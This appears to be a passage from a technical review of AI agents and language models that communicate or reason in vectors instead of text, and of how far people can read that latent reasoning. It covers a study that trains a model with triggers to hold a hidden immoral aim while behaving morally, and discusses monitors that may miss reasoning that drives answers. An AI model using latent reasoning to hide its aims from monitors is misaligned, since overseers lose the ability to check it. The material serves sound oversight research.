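Some researchers have concluded that agents would work better together without words. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat, in which one language model plans a household task and another, the actor, carries it out in a text-based simulation. The planner writes a plan, but the actor receives vectors from the planner's last layer instead of the text, one for each word or word fragment. A small trained adapter converts these vectors into a form the actor can use.

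The table gives the percentage of tasks that actors with 7 billion parameters completed.

| What the actor received | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| The written plan, for an actor trained on written plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| The written plan, for the actor trained on vectors | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| Vectors from a different task | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 |
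| Random vectors with the same mean and covariance | 65.7 | 64.9 |

The fairest comparison is with the actor trained on written plans. Against that actor, the advantage of vectors over text was about five tasks out of 140 in familiar settings and less than one out of 134 in new ones. The advantage was larger for models with half a billion parameters, at 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points.

Du and colleagues conclude that the actor understands the content of the vectors, since it does worse with vectors from another task. The last row of the table makes this less certain. In new settings, the larger model did almost as well with random vectors that kept only the average and overall spread of the original message as it did with the message itself, so the detailed sequence of vectors seems to have contributed little. The smaller model depended on that sequence much more, and fell to 34% with the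 random vectors. The average may still carry some information about the task, because performance fell when the researchers removed it.

Interlat still relies on language during training. One loss term penalises the actor if its predictions after receiving the vectors differ from those it would make after reading the written plan. Without this term, success in familiar settings dropped to 56.9%. Like Andreas and colleagues' criterion, the term includes a KL divergence between the effects of a vector and those of a text, but it compares what the actor will do rather than what a listener would believe about the planner. "Few" was a good translation of "hexagon" under the same kind of comparison, so a person who reads the written plan can't assume that the vectors contain the same information.

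Du and colleagues then trained the planner to send far fewer vectors and to produce them without writing a plan. With eight vectors, the planner took 0.2 seconds to prepare a message instead of 9.2. The actor completed 66.4% of tasks in familiar settings and 60.5% in new settings, where it did slightly better with no message. The time saved gives developers a reason to use such messages even when they don't improve the success rate, and this version leaves no written plan for anyone to read.

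## A world model trained to be translatable into English

Interlat saves time by leaving out the written plan. Barker and Leonetti's system, Somniloquy, also plans in vectors, but it translates each plan into English before the agent acts, and errors in the translation can change the vectors themselves. Somniloquy means sleep talking. The system builds on Dreamer, an agent whose planning researchers describe as dreaming.

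### Dreamer's two-part latent state

Besides its world model, Dreamer has a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor network, which chooses actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe the third version, which Barker and Leonetti used, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). In the journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner and colleagues report that this Dreamer did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. To their knowledge, it was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data.

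The latent state has two parts, h and z. Lightly simplified, with a for the action and x for the camera image:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ) with an image, or zₜ ~ p(z | hₜ) without one

The first part, h, is deterministic, so the same past always gives the same h. The second part, z, is drawn at random from a probability distribution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps memory separate from uncertainty and lets the model forecast a range of futures. In the cup robot, h might record that the robot has just filled the cup and is heading for the table, while z determines whether the water spills at this step. Two rollouts from the same start can therefore end differently, with the carpet wet in only one of them.

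Three losses train the world model. The prediction loss trains it to use h and z together to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss pulls p towards q, so that the state predicted without an image resembles the one formed with it. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, pulls q towards p, which favours states that are easy to predict. Training therefore pushes Dreamer's states to be simple even before anyone adds language. The states also have to contain much of what a person would see in the image, unlike MuZero's, which only have to support good moves.

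The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, but when Dreamer acts, it takes each action from the actor without looking ahead. To obtain a plan, Barker and Leonetti run the actor and the world model forward together from the current state. The actor chooses each action, and the world model predicts what follows. The plan is therefore a forecast of the agent's own behaviour, made without comparing candidate plans. In ordinary use, the agent can depart from it as soon as a camera image differs from the prediction.

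### A narrator that supplies the correct text

The translator is a transformer, the kind of network that most machine translation uses. A linear layer converts each of the 16 latent states into a fixed-length vector, an encoder processes the sequence, and a decoder writes the description one word at a time. The translation loss is the cross-entropy between the decoder's word predictions and the correct words.

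The correct words come from a narrator, a program that reads the simulator's record of where everything is and uses fixed rules to describe the last 16 steps. Barker and Leonetti wrote one for each environment. A narrator for the cup robot might produce "I will pick up the full cup and move to the table". The world model never receives the simulator's record, and the agent doesn't need the narrator after training. People or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) could supply the descriptions instead.

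The narrator's rules determine what each word means. Every training sequence is a known pair of states and text, which helps identify the right one of the 24 perfect translators. The pressure that turned "child" into "punk" is also absent, because no other agent reads the text and the task reward doesn't depend on it. But an owner may understand a word differently from the rule that produces it. If the rule prints "full" whenever the cup is more than 80% full, an owner who thinks "full" means full to the brim will misread plans that use the word.

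Unlike a person captioning images, a narrator in a simulator can mention a hairline crack that no camera shows, because the simulator has a record of it. If the latent state holds evidence of the crack, training rewards the translator for reporting it. A narrator that worked only from the images would instead teach the translator to describe what an onlooker would conclude. The experiments didn't test whether reports learned this way stay accurate on a real robot.

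Language can also be an input to a model like Dreamer. *Dynalang*, the agent in *Learning to Model the World With Language* (2023), receives sentences such as "I put the bowls away" and learns to predict future text and images. Barker and Leonetti point out that such sentences carry hints, rules and instructions from the environment. They don't describe the agent's latent state, so the agent can't use them to communicate its plan.

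In Somniloquy, the full loss is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep + 10 L_trans

with Dreamer's standard weights on the first three terms. Barker and Leonetti chose 10 because it brought the translation loss to about the same order of magnitude as the loss for rebuilding observations. They used this weight in every experiment and left the effect of other weights to future work.

They also trained a second version in which the translator learns as before, but its errors are not propagated back through the latent states into the world model. The translator then reads the latent states without shaping them, and everything else stays the same. In both versions, the translator trains on states that Dreamer formed using recorded images. To describe a plan, it has to read states that the world model predicted without any image, so it relies on the dynamics loss to keep the two kinds of state similar.

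### Checking a translation by carrying out the plan

Nobody can write down the correct translation of an imagined state, because that would require knowing what the state represents. Barker and Leonetti therefore translate a plan, carry it out in the simulator, and have the narrator describe what happened. The translation scores higher the more closely it matches the narrator's description.

Barker and Leonetti compare the translation with the narrator's text using BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one, two, three and four words they share, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the narrator writes "the robot carries the full cup to the table" and the translation has "empty" in place of "full". The shares of matching runs are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and the score is their geometric mean, 0.60. If the translation instead had "takes" in place of "carries", a harmless change, the score would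 be 0.66. With a rule-based narrator, harmless changes are rare because the same event always gets the same words, so a lower score usually means a factual error. However, the score doesn't reflect how much the error matters. Barker and Leonetti also tried many other translation metrics and found only small variations.

A mismatch can have two causes. The table gives four cases in which the translation reads "the cup is on the table".

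| Where the rollout puts the cup | Where the cup ends up | Do the texts match? | Is the translation faithful to the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Table | Yes | Yes |
| Table | Floor | No | Yes |
| Floor | Floor | No | No |
| Floor | Table | Yes | No |

In the second case the world model is wrong and the translator is right, and in the third the reverse is true. The test can't distinguish these two cases, which Barker and Leonetti list among the main limitations of their work. In the last case the two errors cancel and the translation gets a perfect score. That should be rare if both networks are good, but it could happen regularly if the translator learned what usually follows from a given starting point and made little use of the rest of the rollout. Barker and Leonetti trained their agents in environments that changed little between episodes, which makes this shortcut easier to learn.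 Translating from the first latent state alone would show how well a translator could score by using it.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how to separate the two sources of error. They had their language model narrate states encoded from the real future images instead of the states the world model predicted. Accuracy rose from 87% to 92% when the robot arm picked up a cup, and from 75% to 77% when it picked up a bag of chips. For the cup, about 5 of the 13 percentage points of error came from prediction. The other 8 remained without any prediction, so either the language model described the states incorrectly or the encoder had lost the detail.

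Wu and colleagues nevertheless attribute most failures of their whole system, which must also choose and execute a plan, to imprecise predictions by the world model. Both findings could be true if the language model's remaining errors rarely change which plan the system picks. Researchers could run the same test on Somniloquy by recording the images while the agent carries out a plan, encoding them, and translating the resulting states.

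### Letting the translation shape the states

Barker and Leonetti compared their two versions in two deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Crafter is a two-dimensional game, like a simplified Minecraft, that rewards an agent for achievements such as harvesting wood. It normally generates a new world for each episode, but they kept the same world throughout each training run. AI2THOR is a three-dimensional home simulator with realistic graphics. The researchers used one of its kitchens and rewarded the agent the first time it picked up each object. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it at intervals over 15 episodes.

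In Crafter, the translations scored high throughout training, even though the latent states and the agent's behaviour kept changing. In AI2THOR, they also scored well, but the scores varied more and were lower during training. The translation loss was harder to reduce in AI2THOR, which suggests that a kitchen is harder to describe.

The researchers conclude that the translations are about equally good whether or not the translation loss shapes the latent states. In a sense this is the most important result, because the loss is supposed to make states translatable, and Dreamer's states evidently were already. This is probably because they have to contain enough information to reconstruct the image. A narrator that mentions trees, mugs and knives mostly describes visible things, so a readout can recover them without the loss. The loss would make more difference in an agent like MuZero, or with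 a narrator that describes things no image shows.

Barker and Leonetti found that letting the gradients through made no significant difference to return, the total reward in an episode, in Crafter. In AI2THOR, it "appears to lead to higher, and more consistent, task performance". They suggest that descriptive language can improve the representation that the agent learns from. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If a knife covers eight of an image's 4,096 pixels, it makes up 0.2% of the picture, and the world model can leave it out with little effect on its error. In a twenty-word description, the word "knife" makes up 5%. An agent rewarded for picking up objects benefits from a state that includes the knife.

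But this benefit comes from the narrator's information, and not necessarily from language. The narrator reads the simulator's exact record, which ordinary Dreamer never receives in any form. A third version, trained to predict the same facts as plain labels ("knife: visible, not held"), might improve just as much. Without that comparison, the result shows only that a translation loss of this size didn't harm the agent and may have helped it. Five seeds are also few for judging how consistent a method is.

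### Thirty translations of one teleporter

When chance is involved, carrying out the plan doesn't work as a test, because even a perfect forecast of one possible outcome will often differ from what happens. For this case, Barker and Leonetti built a small world in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid environments. The agent has to reach a goal using teleporters that each send it at random to one of several fixed places. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and counted how often the translations named each destination.

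They then measured how far these frequencies lay from the true probabilities, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |true probability − frequency in the translations|

Suppose a teleporter sends the agent north or east with equal probability, and 18 of the 30 translations have it going north while the other 12 have it going east. The frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, so the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A perfect match would give a distance of 0, and if all 30 translations had the agent going north, the distance would be 0.5.

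Some distance is unavoidable with so few samples. A flawless world model with a flawless translator would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 in about 36% of cases, and its average distance would be about 0.07. With four equally likely destinations, the average would be about 0.13. Averaging over many episodes doesn't remove this distance, because it is never negative. Barker and Leonetti describe their translations as capturing the true dynamics "somewhat accurately" and leave open whether the remaining difference comes from the world model or the translator, but part of it must come from the sample size.

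The right frequencies could also come from randomness in the translator. If it samples its words, a latent state that leaves the destination open could still yield "north" half the time and "east" the other half. The text would then match the world's probabilities even though no single rollout contained a definite destination. Translating the same rollout several times would reveal this, since the destination should stay the same if the rollout contains one.

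In this task too, the researchers found some evidence that returns varied less when the translation loss shaped the latent states.

### Turning a sentence into a reward

A translator from states to text also allows people to set goals in text. The agent receives a reward when the translation of its rollout first contains the goal sentence:

R(sₜ) = 1 if the translation of s₀, …, sₜ contains the goal and the translation of s₀, …, sₜ₋₁ does not; otherwise 0

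Suppose the goal is "the cup is on the table". The translation of the first eight imagined steps might end with the robot holding the cup, and the translation of the first nine with the cup on the table. The ninth state then gets the reward and the imagined episode ends. A simpler rule would translate the whole rollout and reward its last state, but in a 31-step rollout this would also give credit to the last 22 steps, which did nothing for the goal.

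Barker and Leonetti tested this in a room from BabyAI, a collection of grid tasks with goals in simple English. An agent first moved at random for 50,000 steps without reward, while Somniloquy learned a world model and a translator from those steps. The narrator described only which objects the agent went to and whether it moved. The researchers then froze the world model and translator and trained four new policies entirely in imagination, one each for going to the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box.

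All four succeeded in every test episode in the real environment after only 100 updates. So did policies that learned from the simpler rule and policies that learned from a reward predictor trained on correct labels for each goal, so the real environment was evidently too easy to separate the methods. Success rates differed inside the world model, where policies trained on the sentence-based reward did about as well as those trained on the label-based reward, and policies trained on the simpler rule did less well.

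Barker and Leonetti stress that the method needs no reward from the environment, but the narrator supplies something close to one, because a text that records every visit to the red key contains the fact that the reward label depends on. In practice, the same narrated experience can be used for any goal the narrator can express, without new labels or a new reward predictor for each goal.

The reward also reintroduces an incentive to exploit the translator's mistakes, which is otherwise absent from training. A policy that searches for states with a certain translation may find states that the translator gets wrong, a risk similar to camera tampering in Christiano and colleagues' diamond example. Freezing the translator prevents its words from drifting but doesn't prevent this search. The policies' success in the real room shows that the search did no damage with four goals in a very small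 world. Matching by substring is another weakness, since "I did not go to the red key" contains "go to the red key". Barker and Leonetti could avoid such sentences because they wrote the narrator, and they suggest a language model as a more flexible judge.

### Reading a world model that stays frozen

Wu and colleagues also translate Dreamer's imagined states, but they keep the world model frozen. They connected it to Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, through a linear layer, and trained that layer together with a small set of additional weights in the language model. For each plan, the world model predicts 64 states, and the language model reads every fourth one. People wrote the correct narrations by hand. According to Barker and Leonetti, this method uses orders of magnitude more parameters for translation than Somniloquy does.

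In exchange, the language model starts with general knowledge of English. Somniloquy's translator, by contrast, has one token for each word its narrator can print, so it can't produce any other words. Wu and colleagues' system could adapt when they mentioned the oil because Llama could already relate a greasy handle to a slipping cup before it read any latent states.

The system's success depended partly on writing out the narrations. The researchers also trained the same language model to pick successful plans directly from the latent states, without describing them. This version matched the full system on the familiar instruction for the cup, but with oil on the handle its success rate dropped from 80% to 30%. The full system's choice among plans in effect passes through a text bottleneck, because the language model chooses by reading its own narrations. Generating the narrations for all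 six plans took 1.3 seconds.

The two systems also train on different pairs of states and text. Wu and colleagues paired predicted states with descriptions of what actually happened next. If the world model always predicts a firm grip where the real gripper slips, their language model can learn to write "slips" when given the state for a firm grip. The narration then forecasts the world better but translates the model's prediction less faithfully. Somniloquy's translator has less chance to learn such corrections, because it trains on states that already reflect the images of the events it describes. Somniloquy can also describe several possible futures, while Wu and colleagues used only the most likely prediction for each plan. In their system, a plan that spills the water four times in ten would normally get a narration without a spill.

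Barker and Leonetti's translations were about equally good whether or not the translation gradients reached the world model, so a designer who only wants descriptions of a model like Dreamer has little reason to let them through. A stronger reason is that doing so may increase the agent's return. Researchers who attach text decoders to latent reasoning must also decide whether to let the decoder's gradients into the model.

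### What the narrator has no words for

If the cup robot's narrator mentions objects and places but never speed, Somniloquy will describe a slow walk across the carpet and a reckless one in the same words, and readers won't be able to tell from the text that speed is missing. The latent state can still encode speed, and the actor can still use it. Barker and Leonetti note that designers can make the narrator as detailed as they like, but they have to decide in advance which details people will need.

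A score against the narrator can't detect this either, because the narrator leaves out the same things. Measuring adequacy would take a second network to rebuild the latent state from the text, as in Bricman's round trip. A less demanding test would collect pairs of states with the same translation and count how often the actor behaves differently in them. If the robot slows down in one and speeds up in the other, its behaviour depends on something the text omits.

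It is also unclear how the translation loss affects the latent space, because Barker and Leonetti judged their two versions by translations and returns, which are only indirect evidence about the latent states. The loss may have rearranged the states so that situations with similar descriptions lie closer together, or it may have added a few facts about small objects and left the rest unchanged. To find out, researchers could train a linear readout on the states of each version and compare how well it recovers the positions of objects, including those the narrator never mentions.

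## How readable latent reasoning is without a language constraint

Dreamer's states could be translated even without a translation loss, probably because they have to contain what a camera image shows. A language model that reasons in vectors has no image to reconstruct. But Coconut and CODI, two widely studied methods for training such models, both start from written solutions, and researchers have measured how much of that writing can still be read from the vectors. Adding a decoder to latent reasoning is worthwhile only if it makes the vectors more readable than those studies found.

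### Replacing written steps with vectors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the vector from a language model's last layer (its hidden state) back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. After a fixed number of these vectors, the model goes back to writing text and gives its answer.

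The model first learns to solve problems in writing. Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and has solved 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. To find her total time, the model writes 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In the next stage of training, two vectors replace the first step, and the model has to write the other two steps and the answer. Later stages replace the second step and then the third in the same way, leaving six vectors between the question and the answer.

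The loss scores only the remaining text, so nothing compares the vectors with the step they replaced. But the model still has to write "30 + 40 = 70" without a written 30 to look back at, and one way to do so is to store 30 in the vectors. Accuracy depended heavily on replacing the written steps gradually. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, a small model (GPT-2) trained with Coconut answered 34.1% correctly. When trained without the stages that included written steps, it answered 14.4% correctly, slightly worse than a model trained to answer immediately.

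CODI reaches the six vectors in a single stage. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trained one model in two roles. As teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the solution and the answer. As student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. A third loss term compares the two roles at one place, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer begins:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ (1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

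The sum runs over the model's M layers, and h is the hidden state at the colon. This term's gradient changes only the student's states. The teacher's state at the colon reflects the written steps, so the student can match it only by computing something equivalent in its six vectors. Shen and colleagues removed the final step from the written solutions because otherwise the teacher could copy 70 from that step, and its state at the colon would contain little of the reasoning. Keeping the final step lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and dropping the comparison between teacher and student states lowered it to 24.5%.

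Both methods therefore involve language, although neither includes a loss for turning the vectors into text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared both with ordinary training. The table gives the percentage of GSM8k problems answered correctly.

| Training | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.8 | 30.1 |
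| Written steps | 41.6 | 59.4 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 |

### Three ways to read a vector

Vocabulary projection carries out the step that latent reasoning skips. It multiplies the vector z by the matrix W that the model uses to choose words, and converts the resulting scores to probabilities:

p = softmax(zW)

If the vocabulary had only the three entries "30", "20" and "whereas", with scores of 5, 3 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and researchers usually look at the top five or ten. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show these readings for Carmen's problem, from GPT-2 trained with Coconut:

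| Position | Among the top three readings |
|---|---|
| First vector | answer marker, 3, 10 |
| Second vector | 30, −20, 20 |
| Third vector | end-of-text marker, whereas |
| Fourth vector | answer marker, 5, 8 |
| Fifth vector | 40, 7.0, 44 |
| Sixth vector | answer marker, 30 |
| Output after the sixth vector | 70, 74 |

Almost all of the written solution appears. The numbers 3 and 10 come before 30, and 5 and 8 come before 40. The 30 then reappears just before the total. The operators are missing, as they usually are in these models, so a reader has to infer the multiplication.

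According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the main limitation of projection is that it assumes a vector lies in the same space as the output vocabulary. This assumption is more plausible here than for a vector from a middle layer, because a model writing ordinary text would pass the same hidden state through the same matrix. Projection also produces only single tokens. In another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, the model seemed to represent 30% as "30".

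Researchers can use a linear map to look for a whole reasoning step instead of a word. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, averaged the latent vectors that roughly corresponded to a step, then trained a matrix to use this average to predict the model's hidden state at the end of the same step when it reasons in writing. The output is another vector, so the method compares latent reasoning with written reasoning but doesn't yet translate it into words.

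The prediction's cosine similarity to the written-step state was 0.61 higher than the original vector's. Chang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the states at the ends of steps may resemble one another whatever the step is about, and a map could score well by learning what they have in common. Training the map on mismatched problems would show how much of the similarity comes from the content. When Chang and colleagues used vocabulary projection instead of the map, the top reading was correct 38% of the time.

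The most ambitious tool is a second language model trained to answer questions about a vector. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an informal attempt on a Llama model trained with CODI. Most questions about a latent vector have no known right answer, so the second model was trained on questions that could be checked, such as what the final answer would be or what the original problem was. Its explanations were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the Llama model was thinking about, it replied with 72, the final answer. It had learned to find the final answer in the vectors, but its replies about everything else were only fluent. Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers because they rebuild the vector from its description.

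### How often the steps can be decoded

Shen and colleagues checked only problems that CODI had answered correctly. The correct intermediate results were among the top five readings in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a stricter test on 1,194 problems. A program worked backwards from the final answer, searching the top ten readings for the numbers that produced it, then for the numbers that produced those. Each number had to appear before the result it produced. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the program found the reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems and some valid solution in 65%. For the other three models, it found a valid solution in only 8% to 17%, because their vectors generally hold results such as 30 and 40 but not the numbers used to calculate them.

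When the program could also take numbers from the question, it found a solution in 93% of correct answers for GPT-2 with Coconut and 65% to 71% for the others. Allowing this is reasonable because the model can also look back at the question, but it makes the test much easier. In Carmen's problem, the program then has to find only 30 and 40, and a correct answer to a one-step problem would pass without the program reading any of the latent reasoning. The success rate is still far above chance. When the program searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, it found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

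Readability falls quickly as problems require more steps. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the program found a solution in 99% of correctly answered two-step problems and 38% of five-step ones. For GPT-2 with CODI, the rate fell from 85% to 20%. Some failures come from the search. In one case, the model added three numbers at once where the reference solution added them in two steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. Still, on most of the five-step problems that the models solved, the vectors supported a correct answer without yielding a solution that a person could read.

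When the model answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, usually alongside a stronger wrong one. In one problem, Bailey has $100 after eight weekly allowances of $5, and the model must work out how much she started with. The vectors gave 40 for the allowances, and then 140 ranked above the correct 60. Someone reading them could see that the model had added the 40 to the 100 instead of subtracting it.

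That search requires knowing the solution in advance, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe also devised one that doesn't. It takes the highest-ranked number at each position and lists the calculations that could have produced it. Then it changes a number in the question and checks whether the highest-ranked number changes to match the calculation's new result. In one problem, the highest-ranked number for a vector was 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. If the 22 in the question becomes 25, both calculations give 20, but if the 5 becomes 6, the first gives 16 and the second 18. The first calculation passed all three checks and the second passed one, so a single pass is weak evidence.

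On 460 suitable problems, this method found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from GPT-2 with Coconut when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. A monitor could therefore treat the lack of a complete solution as a warning that an answer may be wrong, even without knowing the right one.

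### Whether the model uses what can be read

If a vector decodes to 30 whenever the correct intermediate result is 30, the model has computed that result, but its final answer may not come from that vector. The model can still attend to the question, and its layers can do some arithmetic without intermediate vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational for this reason.

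Cutting the reasoning short also showed when the answer stopped changing. On GSM8k, GPT-2 reached its final answer after about four of the six vectors with Coconut and about three with CODI. Llama needed about two with CODI and fewer than two with Coconut. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed more than 90% of their steps.

On two sets of logic puzzles, the models with latent reasoning gave almost the same answers with no vectors. Hao and colleagues had used these same puzzles to argue that latent reasoning explores several paths at once. In a typical puzzle, every yumpus is a lempus, Alex is a yumpus and so on, and the model must work out which of two kinds Alex belongs to. Hao and colleagues interrupted the latent reasoning, made the model continue in writing and recorded the probability of each next step. At first the model spread its probability over several candidates, with 0.33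 on the leading one. One vector later, it put 0.87 on a candidate from a different branch, which looked like a search through a tree.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that the leading candidate was generally just the answer the model had settled on while reading the question. Making the model continue in writing showed what it would write, but not what it needed to answer. They cite a study that found parallel search in models trained from scratch on these puzzles, but not in models fine-tuned from an existing language model.

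The vectors matter more in mathematics. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each vector with the average vector for its position, accuracy on GSM8k fell by 25 to 32 points in three of the models. Llama with Coconut lost only 5.8 points, which brought it down to the level of a model trained to answer immediately. The second method also scored up to 49 points lower at reading its vectors than at reading GPT-2's. The larger model may have stored less in them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also report that an earlier study of CODI swapped vectors between problems and confirmed that the model needed the intermediate results stored in them. That study is the best evidence that the model uses the numbers that can be read from its vectors, though all of its problems had three steps.

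Chang and colleagues ran interventions in a study that covered models of up to 8 billion parameters:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove every latent vector | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one associated with the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Substitute the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
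| Substitute the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The researchers conclude that early vectors are critical and that the sequence carries a transferable plan, but the table supports a weaker claim. Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same without any vectors. The two targeted edits had more effect, but the researchers chose the edit directions with the answer in mind, so the edits show that a vector can influence the answer, not that it normally does. In the last two rows, which are the most informative for monitoring, written reasoning from the wrong problem nearly always changed the answer, while latent reasoning from the wrong problem almost never did. Someone who monitors these models by reading their vectors may therefore be reading something that has little effect on the model's answer.

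The problem also occurs in visual reasoning. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that use vectors to reason about images. For each model, at least one way of replacing the vectors with uninformative ones left accuracy roughly unchanged.

### Detecting a hidden aim without reading it

A monitor may not need to know the content of the reasoning if it can recognise a bad kind of reasoning. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested this with GPT-2, the Coconut curriculum and 12,000 short social situations. Each situation came with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, both written in five steps that were gradually replaced by vectors during training. Ramjee added two trigger symbols to the input. With the first symbol alone, the model was meant to reason immorally but choose a moral action. With both, it was meant to reason immorally and, in most cases,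 choose an immoral action. The second symbol alone had no effect.

The trained model chose moral actions 94.2% of the time without triggers, 91.7% with the first trigger, and 12.4% with both. The first trigger alone therefore barely changed its visible behaviour. Ramjee then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the vectors produced with both triggers from those produced with the second alone. Without further training, the probe also distinguished the first trigger from no trigger, although the model usually behaved morally in both cases. The probe's accuracy on this comparison fell steadily from 89.4% at the first vector to 58.3% at the sixth; guessing would give 50%. Ramjee suggests that the model plans the immoral action early and then suppresses it.

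Both comparisons differ in whether the first trigger is present, so a simpler possible explanation is that the probe is detecting a trace of that symbol, which fades with distance from the question. Testing the probe on a second symbol that induced the same immoral reasoning, but wasn't in the probe's training data, would help separate the two explanations. The method also needs examples of the bad reasoning to train on. Ramjee could create them deliberately, but developers worried about an unknown aim don't have any.

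### Where the readability comes from

One variation of Shen and colleagues' method suggests that the vectors are readable because the same weights also learn to write. In this variation, the researchers trained the teacher separately and froze it, so the student never learned to write solutions. Accuracy fell to 27.1%, and the decoded vectors no longer made sense. Accuracy recovered to 42.2% when the student also learned to write solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their own encouraging results may depend on training with written solutions, and that projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Projection could also fail on a model whose vectors developed only through rewards for correct answers.

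The tasks also suit the tools, because a school mathematics problem has a few intermediate results, each of which usually fits in one token, and a reader knows what to look for. The cup robot's reason for going round the chair can't be broken into results like these. The moral situations are more like the robot's case, but the probe only sorted their vectors into two classes.

Unconstrained vectors have one advantage as evidence. iter.ca points out that a model can shape its written reasoning to mislead a reader, whereas latent reasoning has no readable version to shape. Training never rewarded Coconut's vectors for producing a 30 that satisfied a reader, so the 30 is unlikely to be there to please one. Adding a loss on the decoded text makes this less certain. iter.ca still leans towards the view that latent reasoning is worse for safety overall.

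Little is known about how much the readings leave out. Shen and colleagues studied this by training GPT-2 to write only the numbers that people could decode from CODI's vectors. The trained model solved 34.0% of problems, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. The researchers take the difference to mean that the vectors contain more than the decoded numbers, but some of it may instead come from the full written solutions that CODI trains on in its role as teacher.

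Chang and colleagues moved the hidden states part of the way towards a blend of word embeddings (the vectors that a model takes as input for words), weighted by the probabilities from vocabulary projection. Accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points, although it should have fallen if the unreadable remainder were important. One point on GSM8k is about 13 of 1,319 problems, so the result mainly shows that the change did not reduce accuracy. A fuller test would replace each hidden state with the embedding of its single most probable word. Any drop in accuracy would then measure how much the model relies on information that the word does not contain.

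## Latent reasoning trained so that a decoder can write it out

Several newer methods add a loss for turning the vectors into text, which Coconut and CODI lack. As with Somniloquy's translation loss, the decoder's errors train the model that produced the vectors, but here the decoder has to reproduce written reasoning instead of a description of events.

### A decoder that has to reproduce the reasoning

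Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Planner*, apply this loss to robots. Their planner is a vision-language model that receives camera images and an instruction, and prepares a plan for a second model that moves the arms. The plan can be text, such as "align the gripper above the red cup", or a short sequence of vectors, ŷ. To connect the vectors with language, a small trainable network called a projector, P, converts them into inputs for a frozen language model. The language model has to write out the reasoning r, which comes from human annotations:

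z = P(ŷ)

L_text = −Σ log p(rₙ | z, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose r is "grasp the full cup, then go round the chair". If the language model gives "chair" a low probability, the error flows back through the model, whose weights stay fixed, to the projector and the planner. Training can lower the loss by adding information about the chair to ŷ, or by adjusting the projector to extract information that ŷ already contains.

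The decoder predicts each word from the vectors and the words before it, so the vectors don't have to contain everything it writes. In Carmen's crossword problem, a decoder given "10 × 3 =" can compute 30 by itself, so the vectors only have to supply 10, 3 and the multiplication. Vocabulary projection found the 30 in Coconut's vectors, but a low text loss wouldn't show that it was there.

In the robot experiments in *X-Planner*, the system scored 71.6 out of 100 for progress on five tasks that require reasoning, compared with 59.5 for the best alternative. These experiments used text plans, so they provide no evidence about the vectors. The paper also doesn't compare training with and without the text loss. The evidence about decoded vectors therefore comes from related methods, which researchers tested on mathematics and questions about images.

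### Frozen and trainable decoders

If the decoder is trained too, the text loss can fall because the vectors become easier to read or because the decoder learns to read them as they are. In the second case, the decoder is little more than a readout, and the loss hardly changes the vectors. Freezing the decoder largely prevents this, although the projector can still adapt.

Freezing also guards against semantic drift. This matters little while every training example comes with reference text, because that text already keeps the words' meanings stable. It would matter more if designers later trained the system by reward alone.

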